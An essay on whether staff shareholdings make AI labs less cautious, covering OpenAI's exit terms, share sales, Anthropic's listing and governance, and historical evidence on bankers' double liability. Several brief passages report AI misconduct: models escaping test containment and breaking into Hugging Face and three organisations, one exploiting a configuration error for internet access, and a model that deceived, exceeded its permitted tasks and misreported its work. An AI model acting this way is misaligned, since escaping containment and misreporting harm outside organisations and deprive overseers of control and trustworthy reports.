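The documents governing staff equity required departing employees to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days or forfeit their vested units, the form OpenAI's equity then took. The release OpenAI sent them contained the promise of silence. Other terms let the company exclude former employees from share sales, which in an unlisted company is nearly as effective as taking the shares away.

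Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He refused to sign, and said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times put its value at roughly $1.7 million.

Any shareholder who criticises their company risks lowering the value of their own shares, but this effect is usually small. If Kokotajlo's criticism had lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, a large effect for one researcher to have, he would have lost about $17,000. The exit terms put a hundred times as much at risk, about $1.7 million, and they applied even to criticism that had no effect on the company's value.

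Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that granted these powers and carried his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return. The assurance about vested units should have covered Kokotajlo, but he had made his decision when he expected to lose his equity.

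OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it may still have kept people quiet, since a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. The threat also makes the silence of people who left before May 2024 almost useless as evidence of what they thought about safety at OpenAI. Some may have thought the company was perfectly safe, while others may have thought it reckless but decided that their savings mattered more. Kokotajlo was willing to give up most of what he owned to keep the right to speak, but his case doesn't show how many people made the opposite choice.

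In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees, including Kokotajlo and 10 others from OpenAI, published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate structures were not enough to change this. They did not claim that owning shares had distorted their own judgment.

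The signers asked companies not to enforce promises to keep quiet about risk, and not to withhold vested financial benefits from critics as punishment. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. They had unvested equity to worry about, but also their jobs and their relations with colleagues, so their anonymity is weak evidence about the effect of owning shares.

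### Earlier vesting and larger sales

OpenAI used to require new employees to work for 12 months before their first shares vested. It cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and ended it late that year. The company wanted new hires to take more risks without worrying that they might be dismissed before their first shares vested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Competition for researchers was probably another reason, since rivals were offering them very large pay packages.

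"Risk-taking" here seems to mean attempting ambitious work that might fail. Employees who no longer fear losing their first shares are freer to back a reckless project, but also to object to one. At OpenAI's average award of about $1.5 million a year, a new employee fired just before the old six-month vesting mark would have lost roughly $750,000. Removing that penalty should make early dissent less financially risky. It is unknown whether new staff did speak up more or took more dangerous shortcuts.

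Faster vesting can also let people sell sooner, but OpenAI limited this in its October 2025 tender offer. Employees could sell only shares they had held for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Under that rule, a new hire whose shares vest immediately is still exposed to changes in their price for at least two years.

Longer-serving employees, by contrast, have sold shares for large sums. In that October sale, more than 600 current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each. Around 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million, which OpenAI had tripled from $10 million at investors' request. In August 2026 the company bought back roughly $7 billion more, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*.

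In the launch model, sales on this scale make an employee willing to accept more risk. An employee with $40 million in shares and $1 million elsewhere, who is risk-averse in the way described earlier and faces no rival, wants to launch only if the chance of ruin is below about 10%. If they sell $30 million of the shares, ignoring tax, the limit rises to 29%, because they are now rich whatever happens to OpenAI. But they can also afford to resign in protest, which the model leaves out, so this result is not enough to conclude that the sales made OpenAI's veterans more reckless.

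### Holding back in 2026

The danger became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped containment during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

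During the pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

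OpenAI had meant to put the shelved model into ChatGPT and into Codex, its programming tool, which is a main source of growth among business customers. Its annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, nearly 20% short of its target. Shelving the release may have contributed to the shortfall, but competition from Anthropic could explain the shortfall just as well. The training pause was short, and OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so its shareholders faced a delay rather than the loss of a whole generation of models.

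Jain publicly gave reasons for shelving the model, but did not say who inside the company argued for or against doing so, or whether anybody mentioned the shares. The safety team may have insisted, or Altman may have decided by himself, having just backed a call from Anthropic's leaders for slower development. Without an account of those discussions, we cannot tell whether staff shareholdings encouraged the decision or whether it was made despite them.

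A company whose staff own many billions of dollars in shares stopped training and withheld a product while it was preparing to go public. This rules out the strongest version of the case against equity, which is that owning shares will always stop employees and their company from acting cautiously.

A shareholder might well have wanted this anyway. After the Hugging Face breach, another escape could have driven away customers and brought in regulators, so harm to outsiders was starting to threaten the share price. In December, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, made the commercial case while addressing investors' worries about trust. She said OpenAI would hold back a model that was too capable and that the company thought was not ready, and that it had to be able to promise this in person to customers, regulators and governments, according to udn's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收*. The argument for share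 ownership works best in this situation, because the company can survive an accident and expects to lose money from it.

### The planned listing

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026. It had not settled on a date, and said that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August, Friar told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In early December, OpenAI still planned to list in 2027 but had not announced a date.

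Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is preparing staff for the planned IPO. In a memo on 3 December he told them that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's "north star", ahead of the number of weekly users. Discounting means that a dollar earned soon counts for more than one earned later. He asked staff to plan about six months ahead instead of two years, and to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). Brockman has said in court that he owns shares worth roughly $30 billion.

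He also promised to "thread safety and security through everything we do" and told staff to resist commercial pressures that get in the way of the mission, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. But within six months, a new safety test brings in no revenue, and delaying a model's release reduces revenue. OpenAI also expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. In Evans and Gilpatric's model of firms facing insolvency, firms take less care when weak profits are the main threat to their survival. OpenAI is not close to insolvency as far as outsiders can tell, but it is closer than it was a year ago.

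A listing would also let employees see the same day how much money a breach or a shelved model had cost them. OpenAI's August buyback, by contrast, used the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round, even though the Hugging Face breach had happened in between, so employees who sold then got the same price as if nothing had gone wrong.

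## Anthropic's stock market listing and the staff calls for a slower pace

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading the next day on Nasdaq, a US stock exchange. The offering raised $81 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff and others have a right to but do not yet own, according to Mint. Anthropic sold 956 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, and its founders sold the rest.

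Anthropic was already in better financial shape than OpenAI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. He puts Anthropic's cash before the listing at $131 billion, out of $141 billion it had raised. By Evans and Gilpatric's reasoning, this should make its shareholders more careful. But Mowshowitz also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for computing power, and he reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A shareholder who believes that will think waiting would hurt the company, however much cash it has.

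### What staff can sell, and when

Staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day. This came to as many as 316 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the listing price, a total that also covered former employees, consultants, officers and directors, according to Financial Express. Anthropic had been much stricter in 2025, when it bought back shares from people with at least two years' service. They could sell no more than 20% of their shares, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

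An employee with $10 million in shares who sells as much as the rules allow, while the price stays at $83, receives $1 million on the first day and another $3.5 million from the 35% they may sell after the annual results. That leaves $5.5 million in the company. If a disaster then halved the share price, they would lose $2.75 million, compared with $5 million if they had sold nothing. The $4.5 million from the sales is safe whatever Anthropic does next, and in the launch model, having that safe money makes a risk-averse person willing to accept more danger.

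The trading plans that follow are better at keeping staff exposed. An employee can set one up only during a five-day period around each quarter's results, and many staff must then wait 60 days before selling. An engineer in that group who discovers a serious flaw in a model the day after one of these periods ends would have to wait almost three months to set up a new plan and nearly five months to sell under it. US law already forbids insiders to trade on confidential information, but the delay also makes it hard to do so quietly.

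The delay doesn't affect shares the engineer arranged to sell before the discovery. Once the lock-up releases the remaining shares, employees can schedule the sale of everything they own. The plans prevent staff from reacting quickly to bad news, but they don't require anyone to stay invested until the consequences of their work become clear. For example, employees could train a model in 2027 and sell all their shares before it does its worst damage in 2029.

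Other large technology companies usually reserve such plans for senior managers. Anthropic's broader rule may let its executives discuss sensitive business information with staff more openly, because staff cannot rush to trade on what they hear. This could also help safety, because the argument that shareholding employees act as inspectors depends on their knowing what the company is doing. A company worried about insider trading would otherwise have a reason to withhold that information.

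The founders have to wait longest to sell most of their remaining shares, until Anthropic reports results for the third quarter of 2027 or a year after the prospectus, whichever comes first. They may transfer up to 29% about halfway through that period. Each of the seven sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million and kept around 240 million, worth roughly $20 billion, according to Financial Express. The people with the most influence over Anthropic's decisions therefore remain the most exposed to the share price, as supporters of share pay would want. But a founder who has already received $280 million has much less to fear from the company's collapse than an engineer whose savings are all in its shares.

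The lock-up and the plans also cover only the sale of shares. A listed company has to recover some executive bonuses if it corrects its accounts, but no equivalent rule makes staff repay what they earned by selling shares before a safety failure.

### Who votes and who has money at stake

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of other people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. It has five classes of stock, which give money and votes to different holders.

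| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, staff and founders | One per share; 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company run by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
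| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust is Anthropic's main attempt to give control to people who don't gain from a higher share price. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public version of its prospectus, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. But they can replace most of the directors, and directors can dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, although that dismissal lasted only a few days.

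The directors can own shares, though the trustees have no financial interest. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, holds restricted units worth about $780,000 at the listing price, a sum unlikely to matter to a billionaire. Christopher Liddell, a former White House official, is one of two directors on the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* Financial Express reported that he proposed to buy $3 million of shares in the offering. A director who judges safety and has just bought shares has a conflict of interest much like that of Scholl's risk evaluators.

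Anthropic's first draft of the prospectus left control with the trust, but a later draft gave the founders 50.1% of the general vote, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use that share, so four can usually decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions need a larger majority, and that if the founders cannot agree, the share generally follows the votes of Class A holders.

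Class F stock has no claim on profits, but the seven founders who control it each own about $20 billion in Class A stock. The arrangement stops an outsider from buying control and protects the founders from investors who want a faster pace. The founders still have a financial reason to want a high share price.

The founders seem to need to keep some of their shares to keep control. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* relayed a report that the founders would keep their voting power only while three of them held a minimum number of shares. Libnanews reports that under the final terms, the arrangement begins to end if there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. If eligibility still depends on holding shares, a founder who sold all their shares to avoid a conflict of interest might also lose their voting power.

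### Can founders and staff overrule the trustees?

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. It isn't clear that he is right, because the cover of the prospectus does not list the "limited matters" on which Class E holders may vote, and the Financial Express guide to the five classes does not mention a power over the trust.

A power like this would have a precedent. When Anthropic created the trust, it let a large majority of stockholders override the trustees, and the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post based on the company's filings, later identified the voting thresholds for changing the trust. Libnanews reports that the Class T share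 still has its own amendment conditions. A joint vote of founders and staff would fit among those conditions, so Mowshowitz's reading is plausible but unconfirmed.

If he is right, the founders alone cannot overrule the trustees, and staff who support the trustees could protect them by refusing to vote with the founders. But the staff would have millions of dollars at stake. Suppose the trustees replaced several directors to stop a launch, and the share price fell by 20%. An employee with $5 million in shares would have lost $1 million by the time they voted on whether to keep the trustees. Class E shares carry no economic rights, but the employee would also own ordinary shares.

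There is a case for some way to override the trustees. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that independent guardians at Ben & Jerry's harmed the company's investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. They think this risk can explain why Anthropic gave a large majority of investors a "kill switch" over its guardians. Trustees with no shares can still have poor judgment or lack the necessary knowledge. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body, but not an AI safety body.

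### The founders' pledge and the warnings to investors

The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. A founder with $20 billion in shares would keep $4 billion. The pledge makes no difference in the simplest version of the launch model, because the size of a holding does not matter there.

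The pledge may matter if the founder also has a conscience. Suppose a founder would give up $10 billion to avoid having helped cause a disaster. With $20 billion in shares, their limit is 25%. If they pledge $16 billion of that, the limit falls to 12.5%. This assumes the founder stops caring about the pledged money. Someone who badly wants to fund good causes may care about it just as much, and then the limit goes back to 25%. Carlsmith's plan to donate has the same weakness.

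Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts set aside for charitable gifts. The shares are worth about $384 million at the listing price. So a founder can, in principle, give away much of the money and still vote the shares, which is close to what people worried about the conflict of interest want.

Anthropic also warned investors that its structure could lead to choices that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of its shares, and that it might delay or abandon commercial opportunities to pursue its public purpose. Buyers who took this seriously should have paid a little less for the shares, so a later delay should lower the price by less than if it were a complete surprise. Employees would then lose less by asking for a delay. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the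 prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If investors got that impression, a long delay could still shock them.

The company reportedly asks job applicants how they would feel if its shares fell to zero. The question may put off people who mainly want to get rich, and the rest learn from it that the company might one day give up a great deal of money for safety. But applicants can easily give the right answer before they own any shares. The same person may feel differently a few years later, after relying on a share grant to buy a house.

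Anthropic's warnings to investors also cover keeping its staff and their trust. If many employees joined because they believed the company would be careful, a reckless decision could drive them away, so management has to take that risk into account. This gives staff some power over the company, as OpenAI's staff had in 2023, and again they don't need to own shares to have it.

### A call for everyone to slow down

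In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen AI firms signed "Pacing the Frontier", a call for a slower pace across the industry. Many probably owned shares in their employers. Any who worked at Anthropic signed four months before the company's listing, when most of its restricted units still depended on that listing.

A shareholder could sign for purely selfish reasons. Return to the launch model, with a 40% chance of ruin and a rival that takes $0.3 trillion from any company that waits alone. For an employee with $10 million in shares, the average results are:

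- $9 million if the company launches;
- $7 million if only their own company waits;
- $10 million if every company waits.

This employee gains if the whole industry slows down but loses if only their own lab does, so they could sign the letter and argue for a launch without contradicting themselves.

At lower risks, signing goes against the employee's financial interest, but less than asking their own company to stop would. With a 10% chance of ruin, a launch is worth $13.5 million to the employee on average. An industry-wide slowdown would therefore cost them $3.5 million, and a slowdown at their own lab alone would cost $6.5 million. One signature among 1,100 is also very unlikely to cause either slowdown.

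So the letter is good evidence that some employees still speak out when their lab pays them in shares, but it is weak evidence about whether shares make people more or less cautious, because no source links the signatures to what each signer owned. The signers were also a small minority, since they came from nearly a dozen firms and Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees.

A better test would compare colleagues in similar jobs who joined the same lab a year or so apart. Because share prices rose so fast, their holdings could differ enormously even if their opinions were similar. If the richer group signed less often, that would support Scholl's view, although people who joined earlier may already have cared more about safety.

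The position of Anthropic's leaders fits the same incentives. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Mowshowitz found the same distinction in the prospectus, where the company will accept evaluators on its own but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

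### The dropped promise and the summer pauses

Anthropic had made a stronger commitment in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, which tied the training of more powerful models to safeguards strong enough for them. The policy, as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fall behind. According to the essay, one longtime critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens safely.

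In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The same distinction appears in the launch model, between a company that can wait safely and one that loses business to a rival if it waits.

The timing is consistent with the case against equity. When Anthropic made the promise, it was worth about $4 billion, so a pause that cut its value by 10% would have cost shareholders about $400 million. The same percentage fall from the listing valuation would cost them $150 billion. Staff sold $4.66 billion of shares in the April tender offer, two months after the company dropped the promise.

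But a company run entirely for the public's benefit might also have changed the policy if it expected a careless rival to build the same dangerous system anyway. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely expect that, and they may also find it easier to believe because it protects the value of their shares, so the policy change alone doesn't show whether owning shares influenced them.

Six months later, the company did pause some of its work. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, the practice tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. It did this within three months of a listing that would make many of its staff rich.

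As with OpenAI's pause that September, self-interest could explain this decision just as well as conscience could, because another break-in before the listing might have cost shareholders far more than a few weeks of delay. The pause also covered only part of Anthropic's training. Stopping work on a promising model before anything had gone wrong would be a harder test of whether shareholders can hold back.

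### One researcher who left

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September, warning that AI could kill everyone. None of his Anthropic equity had vested, so he gave up the whole grant about ten weeks before the listing. Like Kokotajlo at OpenAI, he chose to speak out even though staying would probably have made him much richer.

Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, which makes his decision harder to interpret. Those shares may have made it easier for him to afford to leave, and OpenAI had withdrawn the threat to vested equity that Kokotajlo faced. But a warning about AI in general could lower OpenAI's value as well as Anthropic's, so he still risked losing money by speaking.

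His case best illustrates how outside wealth and unvested shares affect the decision to leave. A colleague with the same fears but no other savings would have had a stronger reason to stay until some of their shares vested, and would probably not have made the news.

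## Bankers who could lose their own property, 1867 to 1933

Before 1933, American law exposed some bankers to much larger personal losses than others, for reasons that had little to do with how careful they were. Researchers can therefore come close to comparing bankers who had a lot to lose with otherwise similar bankers who did not. Nobody has been able to make that comparison among employees at OpenAI and Anthropic.

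### Wives' property in New England

In early nineteenth-century America, a husband generally gained control of his wife's property when they married, and his creditors could take much of it to settle his debts. The New England states later passed laws that kept a wife's property separate. Bankers who married after these laws passed therefore had less of their household's property at risk than bankers who had married earlier.

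From 1864, federal law put shareholders in nationally chartered banks under double liability. If the bank failed, they could lose their shares and then have to pay in more money, which could leave a banker with large debts. Suppose a failure would leave a banker owing $20,000. He has $10,000 outside the bank, and his wife brought another $10,000 to the marriage (the figures are invented). If they married before the law protected wives' property, they could lose all $20,000. If they married afterwards, he could lose only his own $10,000, and the bank's creditors would bear the rest.

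*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880 and treats these laws as a natural experiment, a change that affects some people and not similar others. Two bankers could work through the same slump with different amounts at stake because one had married a few years later than the other.

Banks borrowed more relative to their capital, and made more risky and fraudulent loans, if their managers had married after a law changed. These banks also took longer to recognise losses. A bank can delay recognising a loss by renewing a loan that the borrower will never repay. In the long depression of 1873 to 1878, they lost more of their capital and deposits.

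Bankers who married later were probably younger on average, and inexperience could also produce bad loans. But Koudijs and colleagues found the strongest effects among bankers whose liability had fallen the most, and youth alone would not explain that pattern. Some reckless bankers may have deliberately married rich women whose property the law would protect, but this seems unlikely to explain much of the result.

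The most surprising finding is that the New England bankers with less to lose were slower to admit hidden losses. One might expect people with more to lose to be keener to conceal bad news, which is roughly what Adam Scholl fears about risk evaluators who own shares. A likely reason for the finding is that a hidden loss tends to grow, and a banker who will personally have to pay for a failure wants to deal with the problem early.

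### How receivers collected the second payment

Every bank share had a par value, which in this period was the amount originally paid in for it. Under double liability, the shareholders of a failed bank could owe up to that amount again. If a share had a par value of $100, its owner could lose the share and owe up to $100 more to the bank's depositors and other creditors. Senator John Sherman, who helped create the 1864 law, said its purpose was to keep a bank's owners and directors out of "hazardous operations".

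State-chartered banks followed their own state's law. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) reports that 39 states eventually adopted double liability, 32 of them before they had a banking department. States may have adopted the rule as a cheap substitute for bank inspectors.

Shareholders could not easily escape liability by selling their shares. Someone who sold after the bank had got into trouble still owed the money. In some states, sellers stayed liable for up to a year if the buyer could not pay, even if the bank had not yet failed when they sold. Courts widely upheld the claims, although the money often arrived late because shareholders had to sell property to raise it.

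The launch model gives an idea of how much difference a second payment could make. Suppose that after a ruinous launch, shareholders had to pay in the full original value of the company, V. A risk-neutral shareholder with no rival would then want to launch when

p < G / (2V + G)

which is 0.5/2.5, or 20%, compared with 33% under limited liability. The limit is the same as for an employee with equal amounts of shares and deferred cash. It is still far above society's 4.3%.

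Double liability also makes it easier for researchers to separate changes in bankers' conduct from the effect of extra capital. Extra capital makes a bank safer even if nobody behaves differently, because the bank can absorb larger losses. Under double liability, shareholders make the second payment only after the bank has failed, so it cannot directly keep the bank solvent. If banks under double liability failed less often, it was probably because the people in charge behaved differently or because depositors trusted the banks more.

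### Risk before the crash

Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, compared banks under stricter and looser liability rules from 1900 to 1915. His sample was 84 publicly traded state banks in California, Illinois and Missouri, according to Aldunate and colleagues. Banks under stricter rules held a smaller proportion of risky assets, and the value of their assets and shares fluctuated less.

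Esty also found that banks under stricter liability were less likely to move into risky assets when their net worth fell. Under limited liability, the owners of a failing bank have little left to lose, and a risky bet may be their only chance of recovering anything. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection". A company in the launch model has the same problem when it expects a rival to destroy it. Owners who would have to pay personally if their bank failed still have something to protect, even when their shares are nearly worthless.

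Evidence from other places supports the same conclusion. *Contingent Capital and Bank Risk-Taking among British Banks before World War I* finds that, between 1878 and 1912, British banks appear to have taken less risk when their shareholders would have owed more after a failure. *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013) finds that American banks in states with extra shareholder liability borrowed less and made fewer loans for each dollar of capital.

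The results on borrowing are less consistent than those on risky assets. Double liability gives shareholders a reason to borrow less, but it also reassures depositors, who may then lend the bank more at a lower rate. A bank with safer loans and more debt could be about as likely to fail as one with riskier loans and less debt, so failure rates are a better test than balance sheets of whether double liability made banks safer.

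### Did it work in a crisis?

Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee bank stability during widespread distress. He compared states rather than individual banks, using data from 1892 to 1930. States with single liability (the ordinary limited kind) had more bank failures than double-liability states in normal times but fewer during banking crises, particularly in 1930.

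This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that personal liability will prevent disasters, because protection matters most in a crisis. But comparing whole states makes it hard to separate the effect of the liability rule from the effects of other differences between them. Most of the banks that failed in the Depression were small and rural, so a farming state could have many failures under either rule.

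To deal with this, Aldunate and colleagues collected records for about 4,200 state-chartered banks and compared those in six single-liability states with those in six nearby double-liability states, such as Connecticut with Massachusetts and Alabama with Georgia. The banks in each comparison were in the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve Banks had responded to the crisis differently. They also matched banks by size and chose areas where nationally chartered banks, which had double liability everywhere, had failed at similar rates.

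Between the end of 1928 and February 1933, nearly 29% of the double-liability banks got into serious trouble, compared with about 37% of the single-liability banks. The gap was 8.4 percentage points, or 29% of the double-liability rate. If the liability rule had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The table shows where the gap came from. Its rates are calculated from the published differences.

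| What happened to the bank | Double liability | Single liability |
|---|---|---|
| It closed permanently | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Another bank took it over | 8.6% | 14.5% |
| It closed and later reopened | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| It had to raise new capital | 2.1% | 2.8% |

Takeovers account for most of the gap. In the Depression these were usually rescues, in which a stronger bank took on the assets and debts of one that had lost much of its capital. A study that counted only closures would miss many troubled banks, which may help explain why some earlier research found little effect.

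In 1928, single-liability and double-liability banks had similar levels of debt and cash. Aldunate and colleagues conclude that the single-liability banks had taken risks that did not show in their accounts, either by making worse loans before the crash or by gambling after their first losses. Overdue loans were the most important reported cause of permanent bank closures, and runs by depositors contributed only about 30% as much. So depositors' trust was probably not the main reason that double-liability banks did better.

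An important weakness of this result is that the study covers thousands of banks but only 12 states, and all the banks in a state faced the same rule. When the researchers used national banks to adjust for local economic conditions, the estimated gap rose to 10 points but became less certain. A gap that large would appear by chance about 10% of the time if the rules had no effect. When they controlled for several other differences in state banking rules together, the gap fell to 6.3 points, although they warn that 12 states provide little data for so many controls.

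States did not choose their liability rules at random, but those with a history of financial instability were more likely to adopt double liability, which should make banks under that rule look worse. The laws in this comparison had also been settled since 1893, so none was a response to the Depression.

This is better evidence about the Depression than Grossman's averages, but his warning still holds, because more than a quarter of the double-liability banks got into trouble. Results from other crises also vary. Aldunate and colleagues cite work by Goodspeed that found roughly the reverse of Grossman's pattern, with single-liability banks more likely to fail in the Panic of 1837 but slightly less likely to fail in calm years.

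### Why lawmakers gave it up

Lawmakers began to abandon double liability in 1933. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller, two law professors who studied the system in 1992, attributed this to politics. Thousands of banks had failed, and receivers were demanding money from shareholders who were already in financial trouble. Many of them had never helped run the bank. Their resentment grew into a political movement, and the new federal deposit insurance seemed to make their payments unnecessary.

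According to the magazine Reason, Macey and Miller concluded that the old system had worked reasonably well and that the country "took a wrong turn" when it replaced double liability with government deposit insurance. The two policies have opposite effects on incentives, because double liability makes owners pay when their bank fails, while deposit insurance protects depositors without making the owners cover the losses.

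Wilson and Kane (1996), in *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders*, argue that the theory of efficient contracts can explain both why extra liability lasted so long and why it ended in the 1930s. They also argue that the rule worked less well where ownership was spread among many small shareholders. Someone with a few shares in a large bank has little influence over its loans, so making that person pay after the bank fails punishes them without having helped prevent the failure.

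This explanation fits the political one. Voters could accept making a bank's president pay for loans he had approved, but billing a widow who had inherited ten shares was harder to defend.

### Did liability drive away money and talent?

Critics of double liability objected from the start that rich shareholders, who had more to lose from a second payment, might sell their shares to people with nothing for a receiver to take. Martin Van Buren, a governor of New York and later president, warned that the rule could leave banks with shareholders of "low character". Depositors would then have less protection, and a bank might also lose its most capable overseers.

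The evidence gives this objection little support. Aldunate and colleagues cite several historical studies that looked for a drift of shares towards poorer owners and did not find a serious problem. In their own data, double-liability and single-liability banks had about the same amount of capital relative to their debts in 1928. Before the researchers matched banks by size, state banks in double-liability states were also about four times as large on average as those in single-liability states. That was mostly because New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had some of the country's largest banks, but double liability had clearly not stopped those banks from growing.

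Some investors chose double liability when they could have avoided it. In states with single liability, a bank's founders could escape the second payment by taking a state charter, yet many banks there had national charters. When the Federal Reserve asked banks why they wanted a national charter, the main reason they gave was prestige. The charter may have been prestigious partly because it made shareholders visibly answerable for the bank's debts.

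These studies did not measure managers' ability, so they offer less direct evidence on whether double liability drove good managers away. But banks with double liability failed less often, which suggests that they did not lose enough good managers to outweigh its effect on incentives.

A better objection is that when banks make fewer loans for each dollar of capital, as Mitchener and Richardson found, some sound businesses probably go without credit. Judging double liability fairly would require comparing those lost loans with the bank failures it prevented, but the studies of bank failure measure only the failures.

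### More to lose than their shares

Under both liability rules, bank managers and directors typically owned large stakes in their banks, and the law required each director to hold some shares. A banker in either Connecticut or Massachusetts could lose his entire stake if his bank failed, but the Massachusetts banker could also lose money he kept outside the bank. Banks under the Massachusetts rule got into trouble less often.

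So this research shows that people take less risk when they can lose something beyond their shares, not that giving them more shares makes them careful. In a presentation at Sweden's central bank, Koudijs and Mulder (2024) similarly contrast ordinary share pay, which according to earlier work affects only the upside of taking risks, with pay that exposes bankers to losses from particular risks they took themselves.

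Control over the bank also mattered. Most American banks were small local businesses, and the managers in the New England study could refuse a bad loan themselves. Most employees of an AI lab are more like the small shareholders of the 1930s, who would have had to persuade someone else to refuse it. Personal liability for losses would give these employees a stronger reason to object, but it wouldn't make managers more likely to listen.

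The debts were also small enough for personal wealth to cover part of them. The average state bank in 1928 owed about $82 for every $100 of assets, which left $18 of shareholders' capital. About half of that, or $9, was paid-in capital, the most that double liability could recover. If the bank failed and its assets were worth only $73, the shareholders' second payment could in principle repay the depositors in full.

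Shareholders in an AI lab could cover much less of a second payment than bank shareholders could. If a disaster wiped out the roughly $20 billion of shares that each Anthropic founder kept, and each then owed the shares' listing value again, the $280 million each received in the offering would cover 1.4% of the bill. Wealth held outside the company makes a shareholder more willing to gamble under limited liability, but it has the opposite effect under double liability, because it is all a receiver can collect.

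## Bank chiefs with large shareholdings in the 2008 crisis

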